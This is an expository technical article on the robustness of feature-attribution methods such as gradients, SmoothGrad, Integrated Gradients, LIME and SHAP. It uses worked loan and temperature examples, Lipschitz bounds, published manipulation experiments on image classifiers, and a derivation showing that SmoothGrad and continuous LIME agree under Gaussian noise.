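# Robustness guarantees for feature-attribution explanations

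## Feature attributions and what it means for one to be robust

A feature attribution explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model. It gives each input feature a score that represents how much the feature mattered to the prediction. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the attribution as a vector $\phi(f,x)$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$, where $f$ is the model, $x$ the input and $d$ the number of features. Developers use attributions to debug models and to check whether a prediction rests on sensible grounds. A bank or a hospital can use them to explain a prediction to the person it concerns.

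An attribution is robust if a small change to the input changes the attribution only slightly. Users tend to rely on this without checking. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that users often apply an explanation to other inputs they see as similar, and can make wrong decisions if the explanations for those inputs differ.

A small invented case makes the definitions concrete. A bank scores loan applications on annual income $x_1$ and existing debt $x_2$, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and on years in the present job $x_3$:

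$$f(x) = 0.1\,x_1 - 0.2\,x_2 + 0.1\,\min(x_3, 3).$$

Years beyond the third add nothing to the score, and the bank approves applicants who score 0.5 or more. An applicant with an income of 60,000 dollars, a debt of 10,000 and four years in the job has $x = (6, 1, 4)$ and scores $0.6 - 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7$. An attribution for this approval is three numbers, one for each feature, and the common methods produce different numbers.

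### The attribution methods

The raw gradient is the simplest of them. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated an image classifier's score near one image by a linear function and ranked the pixels by the size of its coefficients, which are the derivatives of the score at that image:

$$\phi(x) = \nabla f(x).$$

For the applicant this gives $(0.1, -0.2, 0)$. Job tenure gets zero because slightly increasing or decreasing it from four years would not change the score, although tenure contributed 0.3 to the score.

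Raw gradients of image networks look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the derivative fluctuates sharply over distances too small for a person to see, and that a local average would mean more. Their method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

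This is the sampled explanation, and the expected explanation replaces the average with the mean over all possible noise. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the input's range and saw little change beyond 50 samples. With $\sigma = 1$ in the loan case, a noisy copy of the applicant falls below three years with probability 0.159, so the expected score for tenure is $0.1 \times 0.159 \approx 0.016$.

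Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, objected to the zero that the raw gradient gives to a feature whose effect has levelled off. Their Integrated Gradients method picks a baseline input $b$, such as a black image, and adds up the gradient along the straight line from $b$ to $x$:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

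The scores then sum to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property the paper calls completeness. With a baseline of zeros, the applicant's scores are $(0.6, -0.2, 0.3)$, which sum to the full 0.7.

LIME needs no gradients at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the input by on-off switches $z'$, one for each word of a text or each patch of an image. LIME turns some of the switches off at random, runs the model on the resulting inputs $z$, and fits a simple model $g$ to the outputs:

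$$\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The weight $\pi_x$ makes samples near $x$ count more. Here $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the width of the weighting, not a noise scale. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps $g$ simple, usually by allowing at most $K$ non-zero weights. The attribution is the list of weights in $g$. If switching a feature off sets it to zero, the loan score is exactly linear in the three switches, and LIME without the limit $K$ recovers $(0.6, -0.2, 0.3)$.

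SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value of game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is its average contribution over all orders in which the features could become known:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

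Suppose the features are independent, the average applicant earns 50,000 dollars and owes 20,000, and $\min(x_3,3)$ averages 2. The applicant's SHAP values are then $(0.1, 0.2, 0.1)$. Debt now counts in the applicant's favour, since the applicant owes 10,000 dollars, which is less than the average.

| Method | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad (expected, σ = 1) | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.016 |
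| Integrated Gradients (baseline zero) | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| LIME ("off" = zero, no penalty) | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| SHAP (against the average applicant) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

All of these rows are arithmetically correct. The raw gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while the last three rows compare the applicant with someone else, who is not the same person in every row. On real models the disagreement is often large. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Robustness is therefore a property of a particular method applied to a particular model, and a guarantee for one row of the table does not carry over to another.

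### Lipschitz continuity and the robustness ratio

The usual way to make "changes only a little" exact is Lipschitz continuity. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, who prove such a property for SmoothGrad and for C-LIME, a continuous variant of LIME, use the global form. A function $h$ is $L$-Lipschitz if

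$$\|h(x) - h(y)\|_2 \le L\,\|x-y\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length. The smallest $L$ that works is the Lipschitz constant.

No single $L$ works everywhere for $h(x) = x^2$, because $|x^2 - y^2| = |x+y|\,|x-y|$ and $|x+y|$ can be arbitrarily large. Near $x = 3$, however, $L = 6.1$ is enough to compare 3 with any $y$ within 0.1 of it, since $|3+y|$ is then at most 6.1. The function $\min(x,3)$ from the loan model has a global constant of 1, despite its corner at $x = 3$. Its derivative has no global constant, because it drops from 1 to 0 at the corner, and two points on either side can be arbitrarily close together.

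Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, brought this notion to explanations. They ask that similar inputs should not get substantially different explanations. Their reasoning is that an explanation valid around a point ought to stay roughly constant near it, and that anyone who wants to use it to predict how the model behaves close by needs it to hold there too. They reject the global form, because nobody expects the same explanation for very distant inputs, and measure instead the worst change within a radius $\epsilon$ of the input:

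$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{0 < \|y - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\|_2}{\|x-y\|_2}.$$

The fixed radius matters near the loan model's corner at three years. Their formal definition of a locally Lipschitz function lets the neighbourhood around each point shrink as far as necessary. Under that definition, the model's raw gradient passes with $L = 0$ everywhere except exactly at three years, because it is constant on either side. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the ratio is still 0 for the applicant with four years in the job. For an applicant with 3.01 years, the ball reaches across the corner. The gradient's tenure score jumps by 0.1 over a distance barely above 0.01, so the ratio is 10 (strictly, it gets arbitrarily close to 10). At 3.001 years it is 100. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline has a ratio of 0.2 at all three points, set by the debt term.

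These values depend on the units, because the distance treats one year of tenure and ten thousand dollars as equal steps. Measuring tenure in months would change the values. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't say what value counts as robust and use the ratio only to compare methods. For categorical data, where a small continuous change makes no sense, they take the maximum over test examples within $\epsilon$ of $x$, which is a weaker check.

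Their image example illustrates a large ratio. They searched for the small change to a photograph of a dog that most altered the gradient explanation of a ResNet, a standard image network. The two pictures look almost identical, and the network labels both "bull mastiff", with probabilities 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the explanations differ strikingly.

### Four properties that go by the name of stability

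The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Subhash and colleagues found the same property called robustness, stability and even fidelity, and "stability" covers at least four different questions. The Lipschitz results address the one above, in which the input changes and everything else stays fixed. In a companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) use "stability" in this sense and list it with explicitness and faithfulness as a property every explanation should have.

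A method that draws random samples can also give a different answer when only the random seed changes. With 50 noisy copies of the loan applicant, about 8 will fall below three years, but 5 or 11 would not be unusual, and the SmoothGrad score for tenure would then be 0.010 or 0.022 instead of 0.016. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of its distance weights. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* by running LIME 100 times on the same point and recording the three features it selected each time. On synthetic data with eight features, different runs could select different features. On a model imitating COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, 50 runs per point selected nearly the same ones, so the problem depends on the case. Even when runs agree, the explanation can be wrong. On the synthetic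 data, LIME tended to favour the features that split the data globally and miss those that mattered at the point in question. The expected explanation does not depend on the seed, so a theorem about it needs a further argument before it applies to an explanation computed from a finite number of samples.

Retraining can change $f$ itself, so an applicant may get different reasons if the bank refits its model from different starting weights. Sundararajan and colleagues address the mildest case, in which training produces different parameters that compute the same function. Raw gradients and Integrated Gradients then each stay the same, since both depend only on the function. But a refitted model will usually compute a somewhat different function, and this invariance doesn't cover that case. A Lipschitz bound in $x$ doesn't cover it either, because it limits how much attributions differ between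 two inputs to the same model.

The last sense concerns explanations that select a set of features instead of scoring them. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) call a selection stable if the model predicts the same class from the selected features alone, with the rest set to zero, as it does when any combination of the other features is added back. Here the prediction must stay fixed, not the explanation. In the loan case, income alone scores 0.6, an approval, but adding debt lowers the score to 0.4, a refusal, so "income" is not a stable explanation. "Income and years in the job" is stable because it scores 0.9, and 0.7 with debt added, both approvals. Selecting $k$ of $n$ features leaves $2^{n-k}$ sets to check, which is four for "income" but about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ for an image of 64 patches with 16 selected. Xue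 and colleagues therefore also define incremental stability with radius $r$, which requires the prediction to stay the same only when at most $r$ features are added.

### Robust explanations and robust predictions

A prediction can be robust when its explanation is not, and vice versa. Between 3.01 and 2.99 years, the loan score changes by 0.001 while the raw gradient jumps. Conversely, for an applicant with a score just above 0.5, a few more dollars of debt turn approval into refusal but leave the raw gradient unchanged. A linear model with enormous weights is an extreme case of this, since small changes in its input can greatly change its output while its gradient stays constant.

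The two are still related for many methods. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) relate an explainer's robustness to the probability that the model is locally smooth, and conclude that locally smooth models lend themselves to locally robust explanations. Lipschitz smoothness is not enough, however, to make the raw gradient robust. The loan score, for example, never changes by more than 0.245 per unit of input, but its gradient still jumps.

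It is also debatable how robust an explanation should be when the model is not. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say this depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to trace every influence on the output, including erratic ones, while someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs an explanation at least as stable as the model, and perhaps more stable. Their ratio counts a change in the explanation equally whether or not the prediction also changed. Later relative stability metrics include the model's behaviour in the denominator.

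### Why a proof and not only a test

A test can miss perturbations that a proof would cover, because it tries only some of them. Suppose an auditor takes an applicant with 3.09 years in the job and draws 20 random tenures within 0.1 of that. Only 5 per cent of the range lies below three years, so in about 36 per cent of such audits no draw falls there and the measured ratio is 0, when the true one is about 1.1. A directed search does better than random draws, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had to limit their search to 200 evaluations per point, and 40 for LIME and SHAP, and the largest ratio a search finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows what a random test can establish for selected feature sets. If $N \ge \log\delta / \log(1-\varepsilon)$ random additions to the set all leave the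 prediction unchanged, then with confidence $1-\delta$ at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all permitted additions would change it. For 99 per cent confidence and a fraction of 1 per cent, 459 trials are enough. But 1 per cent of the $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ sets in the image example is still 2.8 trillion, and someone attacking the explanation needs only one. A proved bound rules out all of them, provided someone establishes that the model in use meets the proof's assumptions, such as a limit on the length of its gradient.

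## Why raw gradients and standard LIME carry no guarantee

The raw gradient is robust only where the model bends slowly. Suppose the model $f$ has continuous second derivatives, and collect them at each input $z$ in the Hessian, the matrix $H(z)$ with entries $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i \partial x_j$. Along the straight line from $x$ to $y$, the gradient then changes by

$$\nabla f(y) - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H\bigl(x + t(y-x)\bigr)\,(y-x)\,dt.$$

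Let $\|H\|$ stand for the largest factor by which $H$ can lengthen a vector. Taking lengths on both sides gives

$$\|\nabla f(y) - \nabla f(x)\|_2 \le \Bigl(\sup_z \|H(z)\|\Bigr)\,\|y-x\|_2.$$

No smaller constant works, because at any $z$, a very short step in the direction that $H(z)$ lengthens most changes the gradient by almost exactly $\|H(z)\|$ times the step's length. The Lipschitz constant of the raw gradient is therefore the model's largest curvature, $\sup_z \|H(z)\|$. The same supremum over a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$ is an upper bound on Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's local ratio.

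A limit on the length of the gradient does not limit the curvature. The function $f(x) = 0.01\sin(100x)$ stays between −0.01 and 0.01, and its slope $\cos(100x)$ is at most 1 in size, but its second derivative reaches 100. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.0314$ the slope goes from 1 to −1, while the output is 0 at both ends. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem for SmoothGrad and C-LIME assumes only a limit on the gradient's length. That is enough when an explanation averages over noise, but not when it uses the gradient at a single point.

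### Kinks in ReLU networks

Many neural networks have no finite curvature bound. A network built from linear layers and ReLU units, which compute $\max(0,t)$, is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions where the gradient is constant. Where two regions with different gradients meet, the gradient jumps, as it does at the loan model's corner, so the gradient has no finite Lipschitz constant. The only exceptions are networks with the same gradient everywhere, which are linear models.

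A numerical check of the Hessian would miss this, because the second derivatives are zero inside every region and do not exist on the boundaries. A program that evaluates them at a million test inputs will almost certainly return a curvature of zero.

Take a monitoring system that receives two temperature readings and outputs the higher one. As a ReLU network this is

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \max(0,\,x_1-x_2).$$

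At $(1.005,\,1.000)$ the output is 1.005 and the gradient is $(1,0)$, so the first reading gets all the credit. Lowering the first reading by 0.01 gives $(0.995,\,1.000)$, where the output is 1.000 and the gradient is $(0,1)$. The output has fallen by half a per cent, and all the credit has moved to the second reading. The attribution has changed by $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ over a step of 0.01, a ratio of 141.

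The softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta t})$, is a smooth function that approaches the ReLU, $\max(0,t)$, as $\beta$ grows. Replacing the ReLU unit in the example with a softplus gives the gradient $(s,\,1-s)$, where $s = 1/(1+e^{-\beta(x_1-x_2)})$, and the largest curvature is $\beta/2$.

| Unit | Gradient at (1.005, 1.000) | Gradient at (0.995, 1.000) | Lipschitz constant of the gradient |
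|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.501, 0.499) | (0.499, 0.501) | 0.5 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.622, 0.378) | (0.378, 0.622) | 50 |
| Softplus, β = 1,000 | (0.993, 0.007) | (0.007, 0.993) | 500 |
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | none |

With $\beta = 1{,}000$ the network is smooth and has a finite constant, but the constant is so large that the explanation behaves much like the ReLU one over this step. A finite constant is useful only if it is small. Even then, a Lipschitz bound limits how far scores move but doesn't guarantee that their order stays the same. In the top row, each score moves by just 0.0025, well within the bound, yet the most important feature changes because the two features were almost tied.

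### Experiments on image classifiers

Researchers showed in the late 2010s that small steps could do comparable damage in real networks. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) explained the predictions of SqueezeNet, a small network, on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They used the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences in neuron activity between the input and a reference image back to the pixels. They then changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, without changing the predicted labels. They compared the explanations before and after using the rank correlation over all pixels and the overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels.

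Random noise that moved every pixel value up or down by 8 reduced the average overlap in the top 1,000 to below 30 per cent for all three methods. Perturbations optimised to change the explanation had a far larger effect, and Integrated Gradients was the most robust of the three.

The 30 per cent figure is less serious than it sounds, because the top 1,000 pixels are only 2 per cent of the 50,176 in a 224 by 224 image, and a small change in score can push a pixel out of such a narrow group. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, whereas the optimised perturbations moved the whole highlighted area, in one example from a truck to a cloud above it.

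They explain this with an approximate form of the curvature argument, in which a small step $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$. They add that images are especially vulnerable because they have so many pixels. Changing each of $d$ values by $\epsilon$ makes a step of Euclidean length $\epsilon\sqrt d$, which is $388\epsilon$ for a 224 by 224 colour image and $55\epsilon$ for the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10, which they also tested. So a small per-pixel limit still allows a long step in a large image, and the explanation can change more even if the Lipschitz constant is the same. Explanations were more robust on CIFAR-10, as this predicts, although the network was also different.

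Curvature alone does not change the ranking of features. If the whole model is a single unit $g(w\cdot x)$, its gradient is $g'(w\cdot x)\,w$, and moving the input multiplies every score by the same factor. The ranking can only change in a model that combines terms with different weights, as the temperature example does. In such models, the explanation can also be sensitive to input changes in directions that barely affect the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that most changes the explanation with the one that most changes the prediction score on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and report that the two can be at right angles.

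Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, tested whether they could alter an image so that its explanation matched one chosen in advance. They tried six attribution methods, including the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients, on the network VGG-16. For each method, they altered 100 random ImageNet images, using the explanation of an unrelated image as the target. For instance, they gave a photograph of a dog the explanation of a photograph of a cat. The manipulated explanations closely resembled their targets for all six methods. Every image kept its classification, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

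Their theorem concerns the normalised gradient $n(x) = \nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, which keeps the relative importance of the pixels and drops the overall size. The inputs with one fixed output value form a surface $S$, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, so the explanation can turn only as fast as the surface bends. For a softplus network and two nearby inputs $p$ and $p_0$ on $S$,

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\|_2 \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_S(p,p_0) \le \beta\, C\; d_S(p,p_0).$$

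Here $d_S$ is the length of the shortest path between the two inputs along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's largest curvature in the neighbourhood, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem also requires the gradient to have length at least $c > 0$ throughout the neighbourhood, because a very short gradient can change direction abruptly.

This is a weak numerical guarantee. The path along a strongly curved surface can be much longer than the straight line, so two almost identical images can still be far apart by the theorem's measure of distance. The constant $C$ also grows very fast with depth, because the proof multiplies the norms of all the layers and squares many of them. For 16 layers with a norm of only 2 each, the formula gives about 8.6 billion, before a further division by $c$. The theorem does establish that halving $\beta$ halves the bound.

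As a remedy, Dombrowski and colleagues therefore leave the model unchanged and compute the explanation from a copy of the network in which softplus units with a small $\beta$, around 1, replace the ReLU units. On manipulated images, this restored explanations close to the originals. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explanations still had some effect, but much less than before. SmoothGrad protected about as well but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. The theorem covers only the gradient, but the same benefit appeared in experiments with the other explanation methods.

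The drawback is that the copy is a different function. With $\beta = 1$, the copy in the temperature example outputs 1.696 for the readings $(1.005,\,1.000)$, while the real system outputs 1.005. The copy's gradient is stable and accurate for the copy, but it is not the gradient of the system in use.

SqueezeNet and VGG-16 are old networks, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the general finding has held up. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, still describe attribution methods as highly non-robust. They list the defences that others have developed since 2019: training that penalises unstable gradients, more careful sampling for LIME and SHAP, and detectors for manipulated inputs. They note that these help in experiments but have no theoretical guarantees, which is why some researchers turned to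 certificates. Many newer networks use smooth units instead of ReLU, which makes a finite curvature bound possible. As the table shows, that bound can still be too large to be useful.

### What standard LIME does to continuous features

LIME never computes a gradient, so a kink in the model does not by itself make its output jump. Its jumps come from its own procedure. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default version of the published software for tables of continuous features. It works as follows:

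- It cuts the range of each feature into four bins at the quartiles of a training set.
- It draws 5,000 artificial inputs. For each feature it picks one of the four bins at random and then a value inside that bin.
- It replaces each value by a switch, which is 1 if the value lies in the same bin as the explained input's and 0 otherwise.
- It gives each artificial input the weight $e^{-m/(2\nu^2)}$, where $m$ is the number of features whose bins differ from the explained input's, and $\nu = \sqrt{0.75\,d}$.
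- It fits a linear model to the switches, with a penalty too small to matter at this sample size.

Users can also have the software select a few features before the fit. Garreau and von Luxburg leave this option out of their analysis.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's fitted coefficients come close to an explicit vector when it uses enough artificial inputs, for any bounded model and any input within the range of the training data. That vector depends on the explained input only through the bins its feature values fall into. Two inputs in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, up to sampling noise, while two inputs on opposite sides of a bin edge can get quite different explanations, however close they are. Like the gradient of a ReLU network, LIME's explanation is constant within regions and jumps between them, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant either. Garreau and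 von Luxburg suggest that this may account for some of the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured.

The size of the jump is easy to compute for a feature with a linear effect. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each coefficient depends only on that feature's own function. For a linear term with slope $\lambda_j$ and $p$ bins, the coefficient is

$$\beta_j = \lambda_j \cdot \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b=1}^{p}\bigl(\tilde\mu_{j,b^*} - \tilde\mu_{j,b}\bigr),$$

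where $\tilde\mu_{j,b}$ is the average artificial value in bin $b$ and $b^*$ is the bin of the explained input. The coefficient compares the applicant's bin with the other bins.

In the loan model, income has a slope of 0.1 per ten thousand dollars. Suppose the four bins have averages of 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 100,000 dollars, and the edge between the middle two, the median, is at 50,000. LIME's income coefficients for the four bins are then −0.467, −0.2, 0.067 and 0.6. Income therefore appears to count against an applicant who earns 49,900 dollars and slightly in favour of one who earns 50,100, although their scores differ by only 0.002 and the raw gradient for income is 0.1 for both. Everyone between the median and the next edge gets the same coefficient of 0.067.

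More bins make the jumps smaller and more numerous, but changing the number of bins can also change the coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on a linear model with training data spread evenly from −10 to 10. An input near the centre got clearly non-zero coefficients with four bins. With five, the central bin's average matched the average of the others, and every coefficient fell to nearly zero, whatever the model's slopes.

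In tables with many columns, inputs near an edge are not rare. If each feature independently has a 1 per cent chance of lying close to an edge, about 26 per cent of inputs with 30 features are close to at least one edge.

The weights change abruptly at the same edges. In the loan model $d = 3$, so $\nu^2 = 2.25$ and each mismatched bin multiplies a sample's weight by 0.80. When an applicant's income crosses the median, samples in the old bin drop to 0.80 times their previous weight, and those in the new bin rise to 1.25 times theirs. These changes cancel out of the coefficients if the model is purely additive, but they need not if its features interact. Garreau and von Luxburg found coefficients that changed sign with $\nu$ for a nonlinear model of wine data. Weights that fall off smoothly with distance avoid the jump but can distort the coefficients in other ways. In *Explaining the Explainer*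 (2020), the same two researchers used such weights on the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ with ten features. At $\nu = 1$ the two relevant coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the slopes are equal in size. At $\nu = 0.53$ the second disappeared from the explanation.

Selecting features adds a jump even when everything else is smooth. The top row of the softplus table has scores of $(0.501,\,0.499)$ before the step and $(0.499,\,0.501)$ after it. If we keep only the larger score, the explanation goes from $(0.501,\,0)$ to $(0,\,0.501)$, a change of 0.71 over a step of 0.01.

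Agarwal and colleagues avoid all of this by changing the method. Their C-LIME fits a linear model directly to the continuous values, without bins, weights, a penalty or feature selection. They acknowledge that the default implementation of LIME discretises the features and that their definition ignores this step. Their theorem therefore applies to C-LIME and not to the standard software run with its default settings.

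Standard LIME does carry a guarantee against small changes to the model. If $f$ and $g$ are two bounded models and $\beta^f$ and $\beta^g$ their coefficient vectors in the limit of many samples, Garreau and von Luxburg show that

$$\|\beta^f - \beta^g\| \le \frac{\sqrt{d(9d+4p^2)}\;e^{1/(2\nu^2)}}{p-1}\;\sup_x|f(x)-g(x)|.$$

For three features and four bins, the factor is about 6.9. If the bank retrains its model and no applicant's score moves by more than 0.01, the change in an applicant's LIME coefficients has length at most 0.07, provided the bins stay the same. The raw gradient has no such bound. Adding $0.01\sin(100x_1)$ to the loan score also moves it by at most 0.01, but can change the gradient for income by 1, ten times its original value.

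The results about bins apply to tabular data. For images, LIME switches patches on and off. In *What does LIME really see in images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) found that for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble Integrated Gradients summed over each patch. Image LIME has no quartile edges, but it derives the patches from the image itself, so a small change to the image could still change the patches.

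### Whether the instability belongs to the model

Ghorbani and colleagues raise an objection to their own main claim. The raw gradient correctly measures how sensitive the network is at one input, both before and after the perturbation. If the two gradients differ greatly, the network is fragile and the method has correctly shown this.

This is right about the temperature example, where the output follows the first reading at $(1.005,\,1.000)$ and the second at $(0.995,\,1.000)$. It is also right about the loan applicant near three years in the job, and about the raw gradients in both image experiments, since the gradient computed for a manipulated photograph is still the true gradient at that photograph. An explanation that hid these switches would describe the model less accurately.

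But a correct derivative can hold over too short a distance to be useful. Based on the gradient at $(1.005,\,1.000)$, lowering the first reading by 0.1 would lower the output by 0.1. The output actually falls by only 0.005, because the second reading then determines it. "Both readings, about equally" is a more informative description of what the output depends on around this input than either gradient.

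The objection fails for the jumps that LIME produces. The loan model has the same slope and almost the same score at incomes of 49,900 and 50,100 dollars, but the sign of LIME's coefficient changes because of where the training data's median lies. Each coefficient can be defended as a correct comparison between income bands, but the two coefficients make different comparisons of the same model. Feature selection causes a similar problem. In the softplus example, both readings matter almost equally at both inputs, but the cut-off leaves only one of them in the explanation. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution methods to choices of this kind, which are built into the methods and which users rarely see. A robustness score that measures only the change in the explanation cannot distinguish these cases from the temperature example.

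## When SmoothGrad and LIME give the same explanation

SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients at noisy copies of an input. C-LIME uses no gradients: it runs the model on the noisy copies and fits a linear model to the outputs by least squares. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the two methods nevertheless give the same expected explanation when they use the same Gaussian noise. In their Theorem 1, the noisy copy $a$ has the distribution $\mathcal{N}(x,\Sigma)$ with an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and

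$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = \text{C-LIME}(x) = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)).$$

The $i$-th entry of the vector $\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))$ is the covariance between feature $i$ of the noisy copy and the model's output. If the noise is independent across features and has the same scale $\sigma$ in each, then $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$ and the score of feature $i$ is $\mathrm{cov}(a_i, f(a))/\sigma^2$.

Because of this equality, someone who can query a model but cannot see inside it can estimate the SmoothGrad explanation from outputs alone. The equality also lets a proof about one method carry over to the other, which is how Agarwal and colleagues extend their Lipschitz theorem from SmoothGrad to C-LIME. But it fails for models whose output jumps, such as decision trees, so their Theorem 1, which they state for any function $f$, is too broad.

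### Deriving the two sides

C-LIME chooses weights $w$ and an intercept $b$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(w\cdot a + b - f(a))^2\bigr].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \mathbb{E}[f(a)] - w\cdot x$. Substituting this back leaves

$$w^\top \Sigma\, w - 2\,w\cdot\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a)) + \mathrm{var}\,f(a).$$

The derivative with respect to $w$ is $2\Sigma w - 2\,\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))$, which is zero at $w = \Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))$. This is the only minimum because $\Sigma$ is positive definite. The argument assumes $f(a)$ has finite variance, but $f$ need not have a gradient anywhere.

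The SmoothGrad side rests on Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian averages named after the statistician Charles Stein. In one dimension, the Gaussian density $p$ with mean $x$ and variance $\sigma^2$ satisfies $p'(a) = -\frac{a-x}{\sigma^2}\,p(a)$. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the model to the density:

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(a)] = \int f'(a)\,p(a)\,da = -\int f(a)\,p'(a)\,da = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (a-x)\,f(a)\,p(a)\,da = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))}{\sigma^2}.$$

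The boundary terms vanish if the Gaussian tails decay faster than $f$ grows. In several dimensions, $\nabla p(a) = -\Sigma^{-1}(a-x)\,p(a)$, and the same steps give $\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))$.

Take $f(x) = x^2$. SmoothGrad gives $\mathbb{E}[2a] = 2x$. For C-LIME, write $a = x + \sigma z$ with $z$ standard normal. Then

$$\mathrm{cov}(a,a^2) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma z\,(x^2 + 2x\sigma z + \sigma^2 z^2)\bigr] = 2x\sigma^2,$$

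because $z$ and $z^3$ average to zero, and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives $2x$ again. At $x=3$ with $\sigma=1$, C-LIME fits the line $6a - 8$. The tangent to the curve at that point is $6a - 9$, so the fitted line has the tangent's slope but lies one unit higher.

In this example the raw gradient is also $2x$, but only because the function is quadratic. For $f(x) = x^3$, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both give $3x^2 + 3\sigma^2$, while the raw gradient is $3x^2$. At $x=0$ with $\sigma=1$, they both equal 3 and the raw gradient is 0.

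The cubic also shows that the choice of noise determines whether the two methods agree. If SmoothGrad uses $\sigma=1$ and C-LIME uses $\sigma=0.5$, their scores at zero are 3 and 0.75. If both use uniform noise with variance 1 instead of Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad still gives 3 but C-LIME gives 1.8, because integration by parts produces the covariance only for the Gaussian density. Sarpong and Commey count the perturbation distribution among the modelling choices that define an attribution.

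The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ matters when the noise is correlated between features. Suppose the noise in the loan applicant's income and debt has variance 1 and correlation 0.5. If we consider only these two terms of the score, $0.1x_1 - 0.2x_2$, the covariances with the output are 0 for income and −0.15 for debt. Income seems irrelevant because copies with a higher income also tend to have a higher debt. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ separates the two effects and returns $(0.1, -0.2)$.

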